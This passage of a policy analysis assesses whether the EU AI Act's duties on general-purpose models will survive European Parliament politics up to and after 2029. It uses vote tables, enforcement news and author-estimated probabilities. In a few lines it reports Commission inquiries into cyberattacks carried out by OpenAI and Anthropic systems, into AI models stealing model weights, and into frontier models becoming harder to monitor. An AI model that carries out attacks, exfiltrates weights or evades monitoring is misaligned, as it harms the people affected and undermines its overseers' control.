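The 2026 figures come from *The EU Far-Right Tracker*, in which the campaign group The Good Lobby lists occasions when the European People's Party voted with the far right. According to The Good Lobby, the law professor Alberto Alemanno has used the list to argue that this has happened more than 20 times since 2024. That total combines laws, committee votes and symbolic resolutions. It includes the March 2026 committee vote on the AI Omnibus, but only nine members opposed that text, so most Socialists and liberals must have supported it too.

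The tracker is more useful for showing when the party works with the right. It did so on environmental assessments and methane after talks with the Socialists and Renew failed. It also worked with the right on migration to pass the Return Regulation, the day after working with the centre in the final vote on the AI Omnibus.

Nationalists may be voting with the European People's Party because the two cooperate, or only because they like the same texts. The broadcaster DW points out that nobody can stop nationalists from voting for a text, but that its drafters can write it to attract them. The vote on environmental assessments looks at least partly planned. The European People's Party backed an amendment from the Conservatives and Reformists calling for a review of the EU's main nature laws, and the adopted text includes forestry exemptions from the Patriots. Renew was split, according to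 Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*.

The Socialists and Renew responded the same day by suspending talks on a coalition for the second half of the term. Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026) reports that the talks had included a joint push to re-elect Roberta Metsola, of the European People's Party, as the Parliament's president. According to The Good Lobby, the two groups now want a written pledge that the party will stop voting with the far right. Such a pledge would protect the duties on AI models better than any procedure in the AI Act. If the talks fail for good, the party will have less to lose by seeking votes from groups to its right on AI as well.

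### The sustainability vote of November 2025

The clearest precedent is a law that cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their suppliers for abuses. Like the AI Omnibus, it began as a Commission proposal to simplify existing rules. Parliament's legal affairs committee adopted a negotiating position on 13 October 2025, but the plenary narrowly rejected it nine days later, by 318 votes to 309 with 34 abstentions (European Parliament, *MEPs to vote on simplified sustainability and due diligence rules in November*, 2025).

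The rejection allowed members to propose amendments for a new vote on 13 November. Agence Europe's *Sweeping simplification objectives cement alliance between right and far right* reports that the rapporteur, Jörgen Warborn of the European People's Party, proposed deleting a large part of the obligations and won with the votes of the three groups to his right. After negotiations with the governments, the Parliament approved the final law on 16 December.

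The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions. The November figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements*, and the December figures come from the site's *Corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements*.

| Group | November position | December law |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0 / 40 / 0 | 0 / 42 / 0 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 0 / 47 / 0 | 0 / 49 / 0 |
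| Socialists and Democrats | 15 / 109 / 0 | 14 / 112 / 0 |
| Renew Europe | 17 / 46 / 1 | 56 / 4 / 6 |
| European People's Party | 172 / 1 / 1 | 175 / 3 / 0 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 71 / 0 / 0 | 73 / 1 / 0 |
| Patriots for Europe | 76 / 0 / 0 | 77 / 0 / 0 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 23 / 0 / 0 | 23 / 0 / 0 |
| No group | 8 / 6 / 11 | 10 / 7 / 11 |
| Total | 382 / 249 / 13 | 428 / 218 / 17 |

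The European People's Party and the three groups to its right supplied 342 of the 382 votes in favour in November. They would have won even if the other 40 supporters had voted against them. But those 342 votes alone would have fallen short of the 360 needed at a second reading.

Only one member of the European People's Party voted against the November position, which makes it less likely that 34 would rebel over AI. Renew's opposition might not last either. Only 27 percent of its voting members supported the November position, but 85 percent supported the weaker law that the governments had agreed to by December.

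### How far the precedent carries over to AI

A revision of the AI Act could follow the same path. The Commission would propose to simplify the Act, talks among the centrist groups would fail, and the rapporteur would win the plenary vote with support from the right. Warborn and Arba Kokalari, co-rapporteur for the AI Omnibus, belong to the same Swedish party. But the AI Omnibus passed with the centre's support, so neither a rapporteur's party nor the aim of simplification determines which groups the rapporteur works with.

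The systemic-risk duties differ from the sustainability rules mainly in how many companies they burden. The sustainability rules burden large companies in almost every industry and member state, while the systemic-risk duties burden only a handful of providers, most of them American. A German carmaker had good reason to lobby against having to check its suppliers, but it has little reason to lobby against duties on OpenAI. It may even benefit from those duties if it builds products on OpenAI's models. Mistral is the obvious exception, and the French government has already shown that it will do a lot to help the company.

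The three groups to the right of the European People's Party were also far more united on sustainability than on the AI Omnibus. All 170 of their voting members supported the sustainability cuts in November 2025, while 135 of 174 abstained on the AI Omnibus. They agree that the EU regulates too much, but there is no sign that they agree on what to do about American AI companies. They sometimes vote against the European People's Party on digital laws. EUmatrix describes one such case, an amendment to limit the scanning of private messages for child abuse material, which passed by 235 votes to 203 with support from the Conservatives and Reformists, the Greens and The Left.

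CEPS gives a more worrying example, the EU's rules against deforestation, which the majority on the right postponed and then reduced. A delay gives opponents time to seek further changes. The AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, so those rules are now more vulnerable to cuts than the model duties, which already apply and which companies have spent money to meet.

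### Weakening the duties without a new law

Repealing Article 55 would take a Commission proposal, a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. The Commission has four easier ways to weaken it.

The Commission can raise the compute threshold by delegated act. Parliament could block the change with 360 votes, or the Council with a qualified majority, but the groups in Parliament most likely to object have only 311 votes. A higher threshold would not necessarily weaken the law. At 10^26 operations, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, but the most powerful models of 2026 probably still would. The Code's chairs had themselves suggested updating the threshold. However, if it rose faster than the compute used to train the most powerful models, it could exempt nearly every developer from the presumption. The Commission could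 still designate individual models, but it would have to justify each designation.

The Commission could allow a looser Code of Practice, because since July 2026 it alone has decided whether a code is adequate. It could, for instance, accept a version that no longer requires outside evaluators. Article 55 would still require companies to test their models, but the tests could become much easier to pass. Without a harmonised standard, companies have no other detailed rulebook to follow.

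Lawmakers could weaken the duties by denying the AI Office money for staff. CEPS reports that all votes on the EU's annual and long-term budgets rely on the centre majority. The Good Lobby lists budget amendments in April 2025 that the European People's Party passed with the right, so the centre does not control every detail. Still, if the AI Office runs short of money, neglect by its supporters is a more likely cause than opposition from the right.

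If the Commission enforces the rules leniently, no group in the Parliament can force it to open a case or impose a fine. Members can ask questions, pass resolutions, or try to remove the whole Commission, but removal is far too drastic for a dispute over one company's documentation.

US pressure is most likely to work by softening enforcement. Repealing a law to please Donald Trump would be slow and public, and it would embarrass the parties that voted for the law. Postponing a fine requires no vote, and outsiders may never learn why it was postponed. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 congressional elections may reduce the pressure, but Trump still largely controls trade policy and remains in office until January 2029.

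### Enforcement since August 2026

So far the Commission has used its powers faster than this might suggest. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor their models after release. She did not name the companies.

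The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. Some had not published the required summary of their training data, and others had ignored informal questions. Euractiv had previously found that many developers published only sketchy information or none. Compliance with this duty was therefore poor throughout the first year, when the Commission could not yet impose fines.

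The Commission's tone sharpened in September, when spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order", as Cornelißen reports. On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks by their systems. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

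Uuk writes that the Commission followed up in November by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. A company that ignores a Commission request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

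These two cases will probably affect the duties' future more than any vote in 2027. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers such research. If the Commission wins, the duties will have protected someone, and abolishing them will be harder. If it loses in court, supporters will want to amend the Act to cover testing. That would be risky, because a proposal to strengthen Article 55 would also let the right-wing majority introduce amendments to weaken it.

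### Reviews and elections

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The Parliament elects its president for the rest of the term |
| 2027 | National elections due in France, Italy, Spain and Poland |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the Commission to evaluate the AI Office |
| June 2029 | European election |
| 2 August 2029 | Deadline for a general review of the AI Act |

The AI Act's review clause, *Article 112*, requires the European Commission to assess every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. This annual review does not cover the duties on models. By August 2028 the Commission must also report on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and on whether energy-efficient general-purpose models need further measures, "including binding measures". The wording of both 2028 reviews leans towards more regulation. The general review, which the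 Act as adopted in 2024 schedules for August 2029, is more open about the direction of change.

A review produces only a report, but it gives the Commission an occasion to propose changes. The AI Omnibus took eight months from proposal to law. At that pace, a proposal made in the autumn of 2028 could narrowly pass before the European election, though most members would by then be thinking about re-election.

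The four countries with elections due in 2027 contain almost half of the EU's population, so together they could block any new law, but repealing one would be harder. Even if all four governments and Germany's wanted to abolish the model duties, they would only just reach the required 65 percent of the population, and they would need ten more governments to reach the required 15 states. France matters most because it has the strongest industrial interest in lighter rules. National Rally, which could win the presidency there, voted for the AI Act in 2024 but has since sat in a group that wants much more simplification.

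The 2029 election is the larger danger. *The Creeping Integration of Far-right Parties in Europe*, from the German research institute SWP, reports that far-right parties hold 26 percent of the Parliament's seats and gained support in 22 of 27 countries in 2024. If the Socialists and Renew lost 38 of their 213 seats to the groups on the right, the centre would lose its majority. The European People's Party could still pass laws with the right, but to pass them with the Socialists and Renew it would also need the Greens or others.

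### How well anyone can forecast these votes

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, tested whether language models can predict how members vote. They used 47 important votes from 2024, with 27,770 individual decisions by 710 members. For each decision, they gave a model details about the member, including nationality, group and national party, along with the speeches of the groups' representatives, in random order and without names. They then asked it to vote as that member would.

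The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a weighted F1 score of 0.793 at predicting members' votes, where 1 means that every prediction is right. Always predicting a vote in favour would have scored 0.666, because members voted in favour 77 percent of the time. The model got the group's majority position right in 86 percent of cases. The most useful fact about a member was their national party.

That is a real improvement on guessing, but the model's errors limit its use for predicting votes on AI policy. It was least accurate for the groups at the edges of the chamber and almost never predicted an abstention. Abstentions made up only 6 percent of the votes in the study but 27 percent in the final vote on the AI Omnibus. Newer language models would probably do better, but they would still need information about the text and each group's opinion of it, which nobody has for a revision the Commission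 has not yet written.

A forecast of the duties' survival therefore has to rest on the procedure and on how the parties have behaved so far. For a law that removes or guts Article 55 before the 2029 election, four things would have to happen. The chances are the author's judgement:

1. The Commission proposes to reopen the AI Act: 60 percent.
2. The proposal, or a serious set of amendments, targets Article 55: 35 percent.
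3. The Parliament supports the cut: 50 percent.
4. The governments and the Commission accept it: 50 percent.

0.6 × 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

Each percentage assumes the previous steps have happened, and multiplying them gives about 5 percent. More pessimistic figures of 80, 50, 60 and 60 percent would give 14 percent.

### The chances for each provision

The table extends this to the other provisions, again using the author's judgement, and covers the period until the 2029 election. The second column gives the chance that a new law removes or greatly reduces each provision. The third gives the chance that the provision becomes clearly weaker without a new law, through looser guidance, a higher threshold, too few staff or reluctant enforcement.

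| Provision | Cut by law | Weakened without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and information for downstream companies | 10% | 20% |
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | 10% | 30% |
| Systemic-risk duties | 5% | 35% |
| Open-source exemption | 10% | 25% |
| AI Office's powers over models | 3% | 40% |

The documentation duties have the broadest support, since every centrist group has praised transparency and thousands of European companies depend on the information. They are also the easiest to trim on the grounds of reducing paperwork. The most likely change is a shorter form or an exemption for small developers, which would make little difference to OpenAI or Google.

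The duty to publish summaries of training data will probably survive, because publishers, musicians and authors in every member state defend copyright loudly and have allies from the Socialists to the nationalist right. But developers have strong reasons to reveal little about their data, including the risk of lawsuits. Whether the summaries become informative depends on what the Commission does about the companies that have published almost nothing.

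The systemic-risk duties are more likely to stay in the law than their cost might suggest. They apply to few European companies, and the incidents of 2026 gave voters an example of what the duties are for. Members of the European People's Party who oppose new AI rules also rely on the duties to argue that the existing Act is enough. A greater risk than repeal is that the Commission raises the threshold too far or accepts a weaker Code, perhaps as part of a trade deal with the United States.

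The Commission could weaken the open-source exemption by narrowing it through its guidelines, for example with a stricter reading of the ban on monetisation. A serious incident involving a Chinese open model would increase the pressure to do this, and several parties would like Chinese developers to document their models. European companies that save money by using Chinese open models would resist. The exemption is about as likely to be expanded as narrowed, because expanding it would help Mistral and fit the current enthusiasm for European sovereignty.

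The AI Office's formal powers are more likely to grow than to shrink. The AI Omnibus has just expanded its powers over products, and the 2028 review will cover whether it needs more. The nationalist groups dislike this but cannot reverse it alone. However, the Office can make little use of its powers without enough staff. It has to supervise ChatGPT, large platforms and every frontier model at once, so it may have to ignore some problems.

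The estimates become much less certain after 2029. The chance that the EU removes or severely weakens the systemic-risk duties by law between 2029 and 2034 is perhaps 15 to 20 percent. A Parliament further to the right or a European frontier AI company that wanted the duties removed would make this more likely, while another serious accident would make it less likely.
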